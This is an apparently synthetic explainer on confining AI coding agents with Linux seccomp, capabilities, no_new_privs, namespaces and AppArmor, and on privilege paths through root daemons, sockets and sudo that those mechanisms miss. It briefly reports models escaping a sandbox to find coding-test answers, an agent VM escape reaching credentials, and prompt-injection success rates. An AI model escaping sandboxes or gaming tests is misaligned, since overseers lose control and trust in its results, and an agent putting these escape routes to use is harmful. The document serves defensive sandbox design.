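# Sandboxing AI agents on Linux: the privilege paths that seccomp, capabilities, namespaces and mandatory access control miss

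## How an AI agent gets its privileges on a Linux machine

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools until it finishes a task. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code include a shell among those tools, so the model can do most of what a person can do at a terminal, such as compile a program, install a package or delete a directory. Owners usually run the agent process (the program that runs the model's chosen commands, and everything that program starts) in a sandbox, which is a set of restrictions on what it can do. Linux sandboxes rely mainly on four operating system mechanisms: seccomp, capabilities, namespaces and mandatory access control. These limit what the agent process itself may do, but they have much less effect on what a more privileged program elsewhere on the host (the machine and operating system outside the sandbox) will do at the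 agent's request.

### From a proposed command to a running process

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model can only propose a tool call, which another program has to carry out. In OpenAI's hosted service, that program forwards the command to a machine environment on OpenAI's side and streams the output back to the model. A local agent runs commands on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the command-line version of Codex does this. The agent sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the agent runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and it may do this hundreds of times before the user sees an answer. The same applies when developers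 build their own agent. In OpenAI's *Local shell* documentation, the model sends the commands and the developer's code executes them. The documentation warns developers to sandbox that execution or filter the commands first.

Whatever the command then does to files, devices or the network goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use the kernel by making system calls. When a text editor saves a letter, for example, it makes one call to open the file and another to write to it. Whether the kernel allows a call depends largely on the user account the program runs under. Each account has a number, called the user ID, and can belong to groups whose members share access to files or devices. A firm might put its accountants in one group so that they can all open the payroll folder. User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator account, which the kernel exempts from most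 of these permission checks. Installing software for every user of a machine normally requires root.

A command runs under the account of the program that started it because of how Linux starts programs. The running process first uses the fork system call to create a near-exact copy of itself, called the child. The child then uses the execve system call to replace the program it is running with the new one. According to the Linux manual page *execve(2)*, this second call does not create a new process, and the existing process keeps most of its attributes.

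An AI agent inherits its user account and groups from the process that starts it. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and it keeps its supplementary groups (the further groups an account belongs to) when it switches to a new program. If a developer starts an agent from her own terminal, each command the model chooses runs under her user ID, because the kernel has no separate ID for the model. Unless a sandbox restricts it, the command can read her private keys, edit her files and use every power that her groups confer.

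A child process also inherits access to the files and network connections its parent has open. The parent refers to each one by a small number, called a file descriptor, and the child receives copies of all these descriptors, according to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*. They stay open in the new program unless the programmer has marked them to close. Linux makes its ordinary permission check when a process opens a file, so a child may be able to use an inherited descriptor to read a file that it could not have opened itself.

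People most easily forget the environment, a list of named text values such as the user's home directory or preferred language. A child process inherits a copy of its parent's list, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, and many developers keep passwords and access keys in it. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* guide for Codex describes a setting that lets the user pass on nothing, a trimmed set or a chosen list. It also describes an automatic filter that looks for variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, so a password under some other name would need its own rule. A command that runs in its own environment cannot alter that of the shell that started it, as GNU's shell documentation points out, but any files it writes stay on the disk for the user's other programs to read.

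A command normally keeps its parent's account, but a setuid program runs with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever starts it. The best-known example is sudo, which lets a user run certain commands as root. The Linux man-pages list three situations in which the kernel ignores the setuid bit: the process has the no_new_privs setting, which stops it gaining privilege by starting another program; the administrator has mounted the file system with an option that disables setuid bits; or another process, such as a debugger, is tracing the caller.

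An agent may also have tools that run outside its sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services through a shared protocol, must enforce their own limits. An agent's privileges can therefore differ from one tool to another within the same session.

### Daemons, containers and virtual machines

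A Linux machine runs many background services, called daemons. For example, any program can send a document to a print service, and only the service needs access to the printer. Many daemons, such as an update service that installs packages for all users, run as root because their work requires it.

Programs often reach a daemon on the same machine through a Unix socket, a local connection point that usually appears as a file. According to the Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* (2026), connecting to such a socket requires write permission on it, and the daemon can obtain the caller's process number, user ID and group ID from the kernel. The group that an agent process inherits from its user may therefore give it access to a daemon. Linux also has "abstract" sockets, which have no file, so file permissions do not apply to them.

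Once the connection is open, the daemon makes the system calls for any request it accepts, in its own process and under its own account. A seccomp filter (a list of permitted system calls that the kernel enforces) on the agent process does not affect those calls, because it applies only to that process and its children, and the agent did not start the daemon. The daemon can also send an open file descriptor back across the socket, which is equivalent to duplicating it into the receiving process, according to the Linux man-pages. An agent process can therefore gain access after it starts, in addition to the access it inherits.

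A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest while they share the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own file system and process table, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The code can access the folder that the user selected and a configuration folder, while the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Because its kernel is separate, a virtual machine protects the host from kernel bugs better than a container does, but it does not protect anything that the owner deliberately connects to it.

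### Why people confine agents

Anthropic gives three reasons for confinement. The first is that users can be careless or hostile. Someone may ask an agent to get around a check that annoys them, or approve a destructive command they don't understand. Asking the user before each action offers limited protection. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

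The model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, in both cases to complete the task they were given. Its engineers expect stronger models to make fewer simple errors but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

Outside attackers are the third reason. They may attack the agent's software as they would any other program, or they may hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's README file, which is called prompt injection. Training reduces the danger but does not remove it. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. *Toward Securing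 AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that designers should treat the model as a wholly untrusted user, much as an operating system must stay secure whatever its users do. It reports that four popular open-source agents enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, whereas an operating system keeps those two jobs separate.

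The cause makes little difference to privileges, because the process has the same account, groups and connections whether a user, the model or a stranger's text prompted the command.

### Flaws, omissions and delegated authority

A process can exceed the limits its owner intended when a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox keeps a rule from being enforced. Anthropic mentions a typical case in which a sandbox checks a file path before resolving the symbolic links in it, so a link inside a permitted folder can point outside that folder. Resolving the links before checking the path fixes this flaw, and the general remedy for such flaws is a software update.

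An agent can also have excess privileges because nobody turned on a restriction that would have worked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* guide describes a Codex option that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI does not recommend it for ordinary use, but some containers block operations that the Codex sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests running Codex without its sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. A malicious project can then take anything available inside the container, including Codex's own credentials. Anyone who chooses this setup needs to be sure that the container actually provides the isolation.

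Delegated authority is the power a process has because a more privileged program will act at its request. The user may belong to a group that can send commands to a root daemon, or a sudo rule may let the account run a certain command as root. The agent process inherits this access without any bug or misconfiguration. The same thing can happen on a network. In one case Anthropic reports, data left Claude Cowork through a domain that the sandbox correctly allowed. Anthropic's engineers concluded that permission to contact a domain amounts to permission to use every function available there.

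The main subject from here on is delegated authority. Software updates do not remove it, because there is no bug to fix, and a test that checks whether each sandbox mechanism is active can pass while the grant remains. Removing the grant usually also takes away something useful, because somebody gave the permission for a reason. Delegated authority is hard to separate cleanly from omission. For example, an administrator may have added a developer to a powerful group years before anyone installed an agent. That was not a mistake at the time, but nobody ever decided that a language model should have that power.

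### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has authority of its own and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a Tymshare compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and the staff let it write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

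Hardy argues that the debugging-output code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. The compiler worked with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the compiler would have needed a new check for each sensitive file that anyone added. Tymshare gave programs a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

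Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities, tokens that each both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics. On Linux, "capability" instead means one of the units into which the kernel divides root's power, and an open file descriptor is closer to Hardy's idea. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control and capabilities in Hardy's sense are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

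A root daemon that takes requests from ordinary users is in much the same position as the compiler, and so is an agent that holds its user's authority while it reads text from strangers. A confused deputy like this needs a better way to tell whose authority it is using. But much delegated authority involves no confusion. When a sudo rule allows more than its author realised, sudo still follows its configuration by running the permitted command, so the remedy is to narrow the rule.

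### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show how much this matters for AI agents. Linux documentation is the best guide to what each mechanism is designed to restrict, though it cannot show which mechanisms are enabled on a particular machine. Companies that make sandboxes know their own products and can provide figures that hardly anyone else could, such as Anthropic's approval rate, but they also choose which failures to publish. In controlled tests, researchers set up a weakness and observe whether an agent finds and uses it. They can measure the success rate under known conditions but learn little about how many real machines have the weakness. Incidents show that something has happened in ordinary use, but reports rarely count the times nothing went wrong, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents will occur.

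## What seccomp and capabilities restrict

A seccomp filter blocks chosen system calls, regardless of which account the process runs under. Capabilities determine which of root's powers a process has. Sandboxes often combine both with the no_new_privs setting.

### What a seccomp filter can check

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs each time the filtered process makes a system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the system call number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. Its return value can make the kernel allow the call, log and allow it, refuse it with an error, end the process, or refer the call to another program.

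A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them and applies the action with the highest precedence. Ending the process ranks first and allowing the call ranks last, so an extra filter cannot allow a call that another filter refuses. Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in force when a process switches to a new program, so an agent cannot remove them by opening another shell.

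Some system call arguments are plain values, such as the number of bytes to read. Others are pointers, which are addresses in the process's memory where the kernel will find the data. When a text editor opens a letter, it passes the address of the file name, and the seccomp filter receives that address but cannot read the name. The filter can therefore stop the editor from opening any files, but it cannot allow the letter while refusing the payroll folder.

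Seccomp filters can't read the file name a program passes to the kernel, and this limit has a security benefit. If a filter could read the name, it might approve a request to open a letter, and another part of the same program could then swap in the name of the payroll file before the kernel opens the file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters avoid this kind of attack because they evaluate only the argument values themselves.

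Unix sockets raise the same problem. To contact a daemon, a program first makes a call to create a socket. One argument gives the type of socket as a plain number, so a filter can distinguish a Unix socket from an internet one. The program then makes another call to connect the socket, passing a pointer to the daemon's address. A filter can therefore forbid Unix sockets altogether, but it cannot allow the print service and refuse a daemon that starts containers as root. Blocking socket creation also doesn't affect connections that the agent process inherited already open, so whoever launches the agent should close any it doesn't need.

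According to the kernel documentation, the biggest pitfall in using seccomp filters is checking a system call's number without checking the architecture. Some processors accept calls in more than one numbering scheme, so the same number can mean different things. On 64-bit PC processors, two of the schemes share an architecture code, so the filter has to examine part of the call number to tell them apart.

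The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the system calls to allow and refusing the rest, because a list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever the kernel gains a new dangerous one. An allow-list can also go out of date, but it fails more safely. In version 2.26, the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use to make system calls, changed the call behind its ordinary function for opening files. This would have broken those programs under a filter that allowed only the old call, while a filter that forbade only the old call would have silently stopped blocking them from opening files.

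System call filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, since any system call might contain a bug and most programs never use many of them. This is good protection against kernel flaws, but according to the kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It does much less to limit delegated authority, because a program can send a request to a daemon with a few ordinary calls that much harmless software also needs.

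### How Claude Code blocks Unix sockets

Claude Code provides an example of this all-or-nothing choice. On Linux, Anthropic offers an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets in the sandbox around Claude Code's shell commands. Without the filter, the sandbox still limits file and network access, but nothing specifically blocks Unix sockets. The sandbox's settings panel shows whether the filter is missing.

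Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide for people who run coding agents in a restricted setup, reports that the seccomp filter rejects any attempt to create a Unix socket before any file path is involved, while the same call for an internet socket succeeds. Magpie's developers gave the sandbox read and write access to the folders of GnuPG, a program that signs files and messages. A signed Git commit still failed because GnuPG could not contact the background process that handles its keys.

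The filter also cuts off ssh-agent, which holds a user's login keys, and the Docker and Podman clients, which manage containers by sending requests over a socket. Git can still connect to a server over SSH if the key is in a file that the sandbox can read. The build tool Nx uses Unix sockets to communicate between its own processes, so its daemon and the tasks it runs in separate processes fail. Under WSL2, which runs Linux on Windows, sandboxed commands cannot launch Windows programs, because WSL2 passes each launch to Windows over a Unix socket.

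Some of these failures are intended. For example, an agent that can launch programs on the Windows side has escaped the Linux sandbox. Others are unwanted side effects. A build tool that contacts its own helper gains no privilege, but the filter cannot distinguish it from a client that sends orders to a root daemon.

On macOS, Claude Code accepts a list of permitted Unix socket paths. On Linux, the only setting that lifts the block on Unix sockets is allowAllUnixSockets, which opens all of them to sandboxed commands. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host. Nx's documentation recommends the setting because Nx generates its socket paths dynamically, so a fixed list would not cover them. A developer who follows that advice to fix a slow build may also let sandboxed commands connect to any daemon her account can reach. Apache Magpie advises using the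 setting only with rules that stop the sandbox from reading certain files.

The user can instead run a single command outside the sandbox, which also removes that command's file and network limits. For an occasional job such as signing a commit, this probably exposes less than opening every socket for the whole session, if somebody reads the command first.

### Referring calls to a supervisor

Since version 5.0, Linux has let a filter refer a call to a program outside the kernel, called a supervisor. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure. The kernel pauses the call and sends the supervisor the same information that the filter received. If the supervisor has enough privilege, it can read the paused process's memory to find the file name or socket address that the filter could not. It either lets the call proceed or performs the action itself and supplies a result.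 It can also place an open file descriptor in the paused process.

*landstrip 0.9.0* (Sakkinen, 2026) describes a sandbox whose supervisor checks the socket's path when a program connects to a Unix socket, so the owner can allow some sockets and block others. The check does not cover abstract sockets, which have no path.

The manual page warns, however, that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". When a supervisor lets a call go ahead, the kernel reads the arguments from the process's memory again, so an attacker can change them after the supervisor's check. Filters avoid this problem because they cannot dereference pointers. A supervisor should let a call go ahead only if the kernel or another mechanism would stop a harmful version of it.

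A supervisor can avoid that second reading by copying the arguments into its own memory, checking the copy and performing the action from it. The Linux kernel documentation recommends copying all the arguments before making any decision. But the supervisor then acts at the agent's request with privileges the agent lacks. In the manual page's example, a container manager mounts a file system for a container that lacks the capability to do so. This delegation of authority is intentional, but a supervisor that accepts too many kinds of request becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

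Supervisors are also hard to write correctly. A signal (a short notice that interrupts a process) can cancel the paused call, and the memory that held a file name may then hold something else. Each time the supervisor reads that memory, it therefore has to confirm that the call is still waiting before it uses what it read. A newer option restarts the call if a signal interrupts it before the supervisor has received it. According to the kernel documentation, the restarted call needs fresh approval because the program may have changed the arguments. A process that can install further filters may also keep calls from reaching the supervisor, since some filter verdicts take precedence over a referral. The first filter should therefore forbid adding more.

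A rule that the kernel itself enforces would avoid most of this work. Landstrip 0.9.6 uses such a rule for Unix sockets through Landlock, a Linux security module that lets an ordinary process restrict itself. Sakkinen described the feature as coming in Linux 7.1, and landstrip falls back on seccomp where the kernel lacks it.

### The five capability sets

A seccomp filter can refuse a call even when root makes it. Capabilities control something different, which is whether a process has root's exemptions in the first place. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them, from setting the system clock to loading code into the kernel. Each process (strictly, each thread within it) has five sets of capabilities:

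- The **effective** set contains the capabilities that the kernel checks when the process attempts something privileged.
- The **permitted** set contains those that the process may switch on in its effective set. If a process drops one, it can get it back only by starting a program whose file grants it.
- The **inheritable** set contains those that the process can carry into a new program if that program's file also lists them.
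- The **bounding** set limits what a program's file can grant. A process cannot restore a capability that it has removed from this set.
- The **ambient** set contains those that pass automatically to ordinary programs, meaning programs whose files confer no privileges of their own.

Program files can carry capabilities as well. A file has a permitted set, which it grants to whoever runs it, an inheritable set, and an effective switch that makes the new capabilities active at once. When a process starts a program, the kernel calculates its new permitted set with this rule:

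> new permitted = (inheritable AND file inheritable) OR (file permitted AND bounding) OR ambient

AND keeps only the capabilities in both sets, and OR combines the sets. If the file has capabilities or a setuid bit, the kernel empties the ambient set before it applies the rule.

Suppose an ordinary user starts a web server that needs port 80. Linux reserves ports below 1024 for processes with the CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE capability. The administrator has put only that capability in the permitted set of the server's executable file and turned on the file's effective bit. The user's process has a full bounding set, and its other four capability sets are empty.

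| Part of the rule | Without no_new_privs | With no_new_privs |
|---|---|---|
| inheritable AND file inheritable | Empty | Empty |
| file permitted AND bounding | CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE | Empty, because the kernel ignores the file's capabilities |
| ambient | Empty | Empty |
| **New permitted set** | **CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE** | **Empty** |

If no_new_privs is set, the server starts but cannot open port 80. Otherwise, it can open the port. If it then starts a helper program whose file carries no capabilities, the helper gets none.

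Removing the capability from the bounding set would also block the grant, but it can prevent the program from starting. The kernel refuses to run a file whose effective bit is set if the process would not receive every capability in the file's permitted set. This protects older programs that cannot check which capabilities they have and might behave dangerously with only some of them.

When a process with user ID 0 starts a program, the kernel normally acts as if the file carried every capability, so the rule reduces to inheritable OR bounding. The same happens when an ordinary user starts a setuid-root program with no capabilities attached. Root inside a container can therefore be much weaker than root on the host if the container's bounding set is small. However, the bounding set does not restrict capabilities already in the inheritable set, so whoever configures the container should remove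 unwanted capabilities from both.

### Capabilities that come close to full root

Capabilities divide root's power to limit the damage if someone takes over a program that needs only part of it. This works well for CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, which is useful for little except opening low-numbered ports. Some other capabilities are so broad that a process with just one of them may be able to do most of what root can.

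| Capability | What it allows |
|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mounting file systems, changing namespaces, administering many device drivers and dozens of other operations |
| CAP_SETUID | Switching to any user ID, including root's |
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Reading, writing and executing files regardless of their permissions |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading code into the kernel |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Reading and changing the memory of other users' processes |
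| CAP_SYS_RAWIO | Direct access to the computer's memory and hardware |
| CAP_SETFCAP | Attaching any capability to a program file |

The manual page calls only CAP_SYS_ADMIN "the new root", but the powers it lists for the other six justify similar caution. CAP_SYS_ADMIN grew so large because developers kept attaching new kernel features to it. They have since created narrower capabilities for some of those features, such as one for performance monitoring in Linux 5.8. A program can now monitor performance with less privilege, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes the old powers.

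CAP_SYS_ADMIN can also weaken seccomp, because it lets a tracing process suspend the seccomp filters of the process it traces. CAP_SETUID lets a process give a false user ID when it passes its credentials over a Unix socket, so a daemon that relies on those credentials may serve the wrong caller. The remedy in both cases is to withhold the capability from the agent process.

The number of capabilities an agent process has is therefore a poor measure of risk, since a process with ten minor ones may be far safer than one with only CAP_SYS_MODULE. Risk also depends on where the process has them. Inside a user namespace, which gives a process its own set of user IDs, a capability applies only to resources that belong to that namespace.

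### What no_new_privs blocks

Any process can turn on no_new_privs, and nothing can turn it off again for that process or its descendants. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, starting a program then cannot give a process any privilege it didn't already have. Setuid and setgid bits no longer change the user or group ID, so an agent can still start sudo, but sudo will not run as root. File capabilities add nothing to the permitted set, and security modules such as SELinux do not relax their rules for the new program.

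An unprivileged process has to turn on no_new_privs before it can install a seccomp filter. According to the Linux man-pages, this protects setuid programs that start as root and then make a system call to give up that privilege. A hostile filter could make the call return success without carrying it out, and the program would continue as root. With no_new_privs on, the program doesn't gain root privileges when it starts.

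A process must set no_new_privs before it installs a seccomp filter, unless it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. An ordinary user's sandbox that installs its own filter must therefore have no_new_privs set, but a sandbox that a root daemon sets up may have only the filter. A deployer who finds a filter should still check for no_new_privs.

The no_new_privs setting does not take away anything a process already has. A process running as root remains root, and capabilities in its ambient set still pass to the ordinary programs it starts. According to the kernel documentation, the setting also does not prevent privilege changes that don't involve starting a program. A sufficiently privileged process can still switch to another user ID, and any process can still receive open file descriptors over a Unix socket.

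Like a seccomp filter, no_new_privs cannot affect a daemon that is already running with its own privileges, because the daemon does not descend from the agent process. The agent can send the daemon a request without starting a program. If the daemon starts one to fulfil the request, the new process descends from the daemon and normally runs with the daemon's privileges, even though the agent chose what it should do.

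The no_new_privs setting also does not cover the user's own programs. The kernel documentation describes a stronger arrangement in which every process under an account has no_new_privs. An attacker who controls the account then cannot gain privilege by attacking setuid programs directly, and would first have to compromise a process without the setting. A developer who runs an agent under her own account does not get this benefit, because her terminal and editor normally lack the setting. She would need to give the agent its own account.

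### Whose process the kernel checks

The three mechanisms answer different questions, but each of them applies to the process that makes the call.

| Mechanism | What it decides | What the kernel examines |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Whether a process may make a particular system call | The call's number, architecture and raw arguments, but no user ID or capabilities |
| Capabilities | Whether a process may use one of root's powers | The effective set of the process that makes the call |
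| no_new_privs | Whether a process can gain privilege by starting a program | The setting on the process that starts the program |

Suppose an agent process has no capabilities, has no_new_privs turned on, and has a seccomp filter that allows Unix sockets because the developer's build tool needs them. The process asks a root daemon to install a package. The filter allows the calls that create the socket, connect it and send the request. None of those calls requires a capability, and no_new_privs has no effect because the agent process does not start a program. When the daemon installs the package, the kernel checks the daemon's seccomp filters and capabilities, not the agent's. If the agent should not be able to install software, the daemon has to refuse the request, either under its own rules or after consulting polkit, the service that many daemons use to decide what a caller may do.

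## What namespaces and mandatory access control restrict

A root daemon can act for an agent process only if the process can reach it. Namespaces can prevent this by hiding the daemon's socket from the process. Mandatory access control, a set of rules that apply regardless of what a file's owner permits, can block the connection even when the socket is visible. Both can therefore limit delegated authority more than seccomp filters or capabilities do, but only if someone hides the right socket or writes the right rule.

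### What each namespace hides

A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of something that the whole machine normally shares. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types:

| Namespace | What its processes have to themselves |
|---|---|
| Mount | The list of mounted file systems, and so the directory tree |
| PID (process) | Process numbers |
| Network | Network devices, routes, firewall rules, port numbers and abstract Unix sockets |
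| User | User IDs, group IDs and capabilities |
| IPC | Message queues and other older ways for programs to exchange data |
| UTS | The machine's name |
| Cgroup | The visible top of the tree of control groups, which the kernel uses to ration resources |
| Time | The clocks that count time since the machine started |

A sandbox can have its own namespaces of some types and share the rest with the host. By default, Docker gives a container its own mount, process and network namespaces but leaves it in the host's user namespace. Root in such a container therefore also has user ID 0 on the host, although with fewer capabilities.

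Processes in different mount namespaces see separate directory trees, according to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*. A sandbox can therefore give an agent a tree that contains the system's programs and one project folder but not the developer's private keys. If the agent tries to open the keys, it gets the same error as for a file that never existed. A new namespace starts as a copy of its creator's mount list, so it hides nothing until the sandbox removes parts of the tree or builds a new one.

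A process namespace numbers its processes separately, starting at 1. In an example from the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a shell started in new user, mount and process namespaces has process ID 1. After the shell mounts a fresh copy of /proc, the directory through which Linux reports on running programs, a process listing shows only the shell and the listing program. If the host's /proc were still in place, the listing would show the host's processes. An agent in its own process namespace cannot stop or trace a program outside that namespace, because it has no process ID for the program. It can still send the program a request over a socket, which does not require a process ID.

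A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, the internal connection that programs on one machine use to communicate. This device is separate from the host's, so an agent in the new namespace cannot reach a database that listens only on the host's loopback device. The owner can restore outside access with a pair of virtual network devices that connects two namespaces like a cable. Firewall rules then control which traffic passes between them.

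### Which sockets an agent process can reach

A different namespace governs each of the two kinds of Unix socket. An agent can reach a named socket, which appears as a file, only if the file is in the agent's mount namespace. A private network namespace doesn't block access to a named socket, so an agent with no network access can still send requests to a daemon whose socket is in a folder the agent can see, and that daemon may have full network access.

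The network namespace isolates abstract sockets, according to the Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*. Programs in a container that shares the host's network namespace can therefore reach the host's abstract sockets. File permissions do not protect those sockets, so each daemon has to check who is connecting.

| Connection | When an agent process can use it |
|---|---|
| Named Unix socket | The file is in its mount namespace and the permissions let it write to the socket |
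| Abstract Unix socket | It shares a network namespace with the socket |
| Port on the host's loopback device | It shares the host's network namespace |
| Connection it inherited already open | Always |

Namespaces hide only what a container's owner does not share with it. Suppose a developer wants an agent in a container to read one daemon's status file. She shares the whole folder where daemons keep their runtime files, which also exposes several sockets. A read-only mount would prevent changes to the files but would not stop the agent from connecting to the sockets. She should share only the status file. Owners sometimes share a socket deliberately, such as Docker's, so that programs in the container can start other containers.

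When a daemon and its caller are in different user namespaces, the kernel translates the caller's user ID into the matching ID in the daemon's namespace. A process that is root inside its sandbox may therefore appear to a host daemon as the developer who started it. This prevents the process from being treated as the host's root, but the daemon will still do anything for the agent that it would do for the developer.

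An administrator can check which namespaces an agent shares with a daemon by comparing their namespace identifiers, which Linux provides for every process and which match when a namespace is shared. If the network identifiers match, the agent can reach the daemon's abstract sockets. Different mount identifiers mean that the two have separate directory trees, but those trees may still have a folder in common.

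### Root inside a user namespace

When a process creates a user namespace, the kernel gives it every capability in that namespace and removes those it had in its previous one, even if the process was running as root. Each capability then works only on resources that the new user namespace governs.

The kernel decides which resources those are by recording a user namespace as the owner of every other kind of namespace. If a process creates a user namespace and then a network namespace, the user namespace owns the network namespace. When a process later attempts a privileged network operation, the kernel checks the process's capabilities in that user namespace. Some resources don't belong to any namespace type, so only a process with privileges in the host's original user namespace can change them.

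Suppose a developer with user ID 1000 starts a sandbox that has its own mount and UTS namespaces and maps her ID to 0 inside.

| What a process in the sandbox attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the machine's name | Succeeds, but only within the sandbox |
| Mount a temporary file system held in memory | Succeeds, but only within the sandbox |
| Mount a disk | Fails |
| Set the system clock | Fails |
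| Load code into the kernel | Fails |
| Open a file that only the host's root may read | Fails, because the kernel compares the file's owner with user 1000 |

An ordinary user can normally map only her own ID into a user namespace. If a program file's owner has no ID inside the namespace, the kernel runs the program but ignores its setuid bit. The host's root has no ID inside this developer's sandbox, so sudo would start there without gaining root's privileges. Container tools that run without root often use a setuid program to map a wider range of IDs, and setuid programs inside the namespace can then switch between the IDs in that range.

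A sandbox can also map the developer's ID to itself, so that she is user 1000 inside and outside. The sandbox's setup program still starts with every capability in the new namespace, but it normally loses them when it starts the agent's command, because the command does not run as user 0 there. This mapping is better for an agent that doesn't need to mount anything or configure a network.

### The dispute over user namespaces

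Since Linux 3.8, an unprivileged user has been able to create a user namespace and use the capabilities it grants to create the other types of namespace. Before that, a sandboxing tool generally had to run as root or as a setuid-root program, so a flaw in the tool could give an attacker control of the host. Bubblewrap, a small program that Claude Code uses on Linux to set up namespaces, can now run with the user's own privileges.

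The Linux man-pages explain this design. Kernel developers had reserved many features for root because ordinary users could have used them to confuse setuid-root programs. That danger largely disappears inside a user namespace, where no program can gain more privilege than the namespace's own root has.

Critics worry about the kernel code that user namespaces expose. Much of the code for mounting file systems and configuring networks used to run only for root. With user namespaces, any user can reach a large part of it, and a bug there may let them become root on the host. User namespaces also let ordinary users drop their membership of a group, which previously required privilege. This gave them access to files that some administrators had protected by giving the file's group less access than everyone else. Linux 3.19 introduced a control that closed this gap.

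The argument also applies to kernels inside virtual machines. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers showed in July 2026 that a locally run Cowork agent could reach files its user had not shared. The article lists disabling unprivileged user namespaces among the precautions for people who still run Cowork locally.

Several distributions let an administrator disable user namespaces for all ordinary users. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, considers that setting too blunt because it can break programs that need user namespaces. An exploit generally targets a specific application, so denying that application user namespaces is usually enough. Ubuntu therefore enforces the restriction through AppArmor, a Linux mandatory access control system. Only programs whose AppArmor profile grants permission may use unprivileged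 user namespaces, according to the Ubuntu bug report *Add infrastructure to support enabling userns restrictions via sysctl.d file* on Launchpad.

Ubuntu 24.04 restricted unprivileged user namespaces by default, and bubblewrap stopped working for many people. Ubuntu exempted a number of specific applications but not general-purpose tools. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that a tool that can start any program in a new user namespace would extend its exemption to every program on the machine. Ubuntu's own copy of bubblewrap got no exemption for the same reason, according to Launchpad's *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*.

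A developer in the same Launchpad discussion called it "counter-intuitive" to make programs run without a sandbox for the sake of security. He distributed his program as an archive that people unpacked in their home directories. The program had never needed root, but both remedies, installing an AppArmor profile and turning off the restriction, required it. His complaint also applies to coding agents, since a developer whose sandbox won't start may run the agent without one.

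The usual fix is an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap create user namespaces. *Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024) gives a short profile that leaves bubblewrap otherwise unconfined, so any program that can start bubblewrap can bypass the restriction. The AppArmor project's narrower profile suits an agent much better because it allows bubblewrap the capabilities it needs for setup and denies them to the programs bubblewrap starts. Ubuntu accepts that the restriction has gaps of this kind, and its *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes it as imperfect but better than no protection.

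For most agents, the owner doesn't have to choose between the two positions, because the sandbox needs one user namespace when it starts and the agent's commands rarely need to create another. The sandbox can start and then block new user namespaces, using either a seccomp filter or the kernel's limit on their number. This block would break some legitimate work, such as building containers or running a web browser that sandboxes its own pages. An agent that does such work is probably better off in a virtual machine.

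### One kernel for every mechanism

The kernel enforces namespaces, seccomp filters, capabilities and mandatory access control, so one serious kernel flaw can defeat them all. In September 2026, Linux Journal reported on a flaw, CVE-2026-80521, that could let an unprivileged process in a container gain root privileges on the host. Linux Journal has also reported critical flaws in the AppArmor security module itself.

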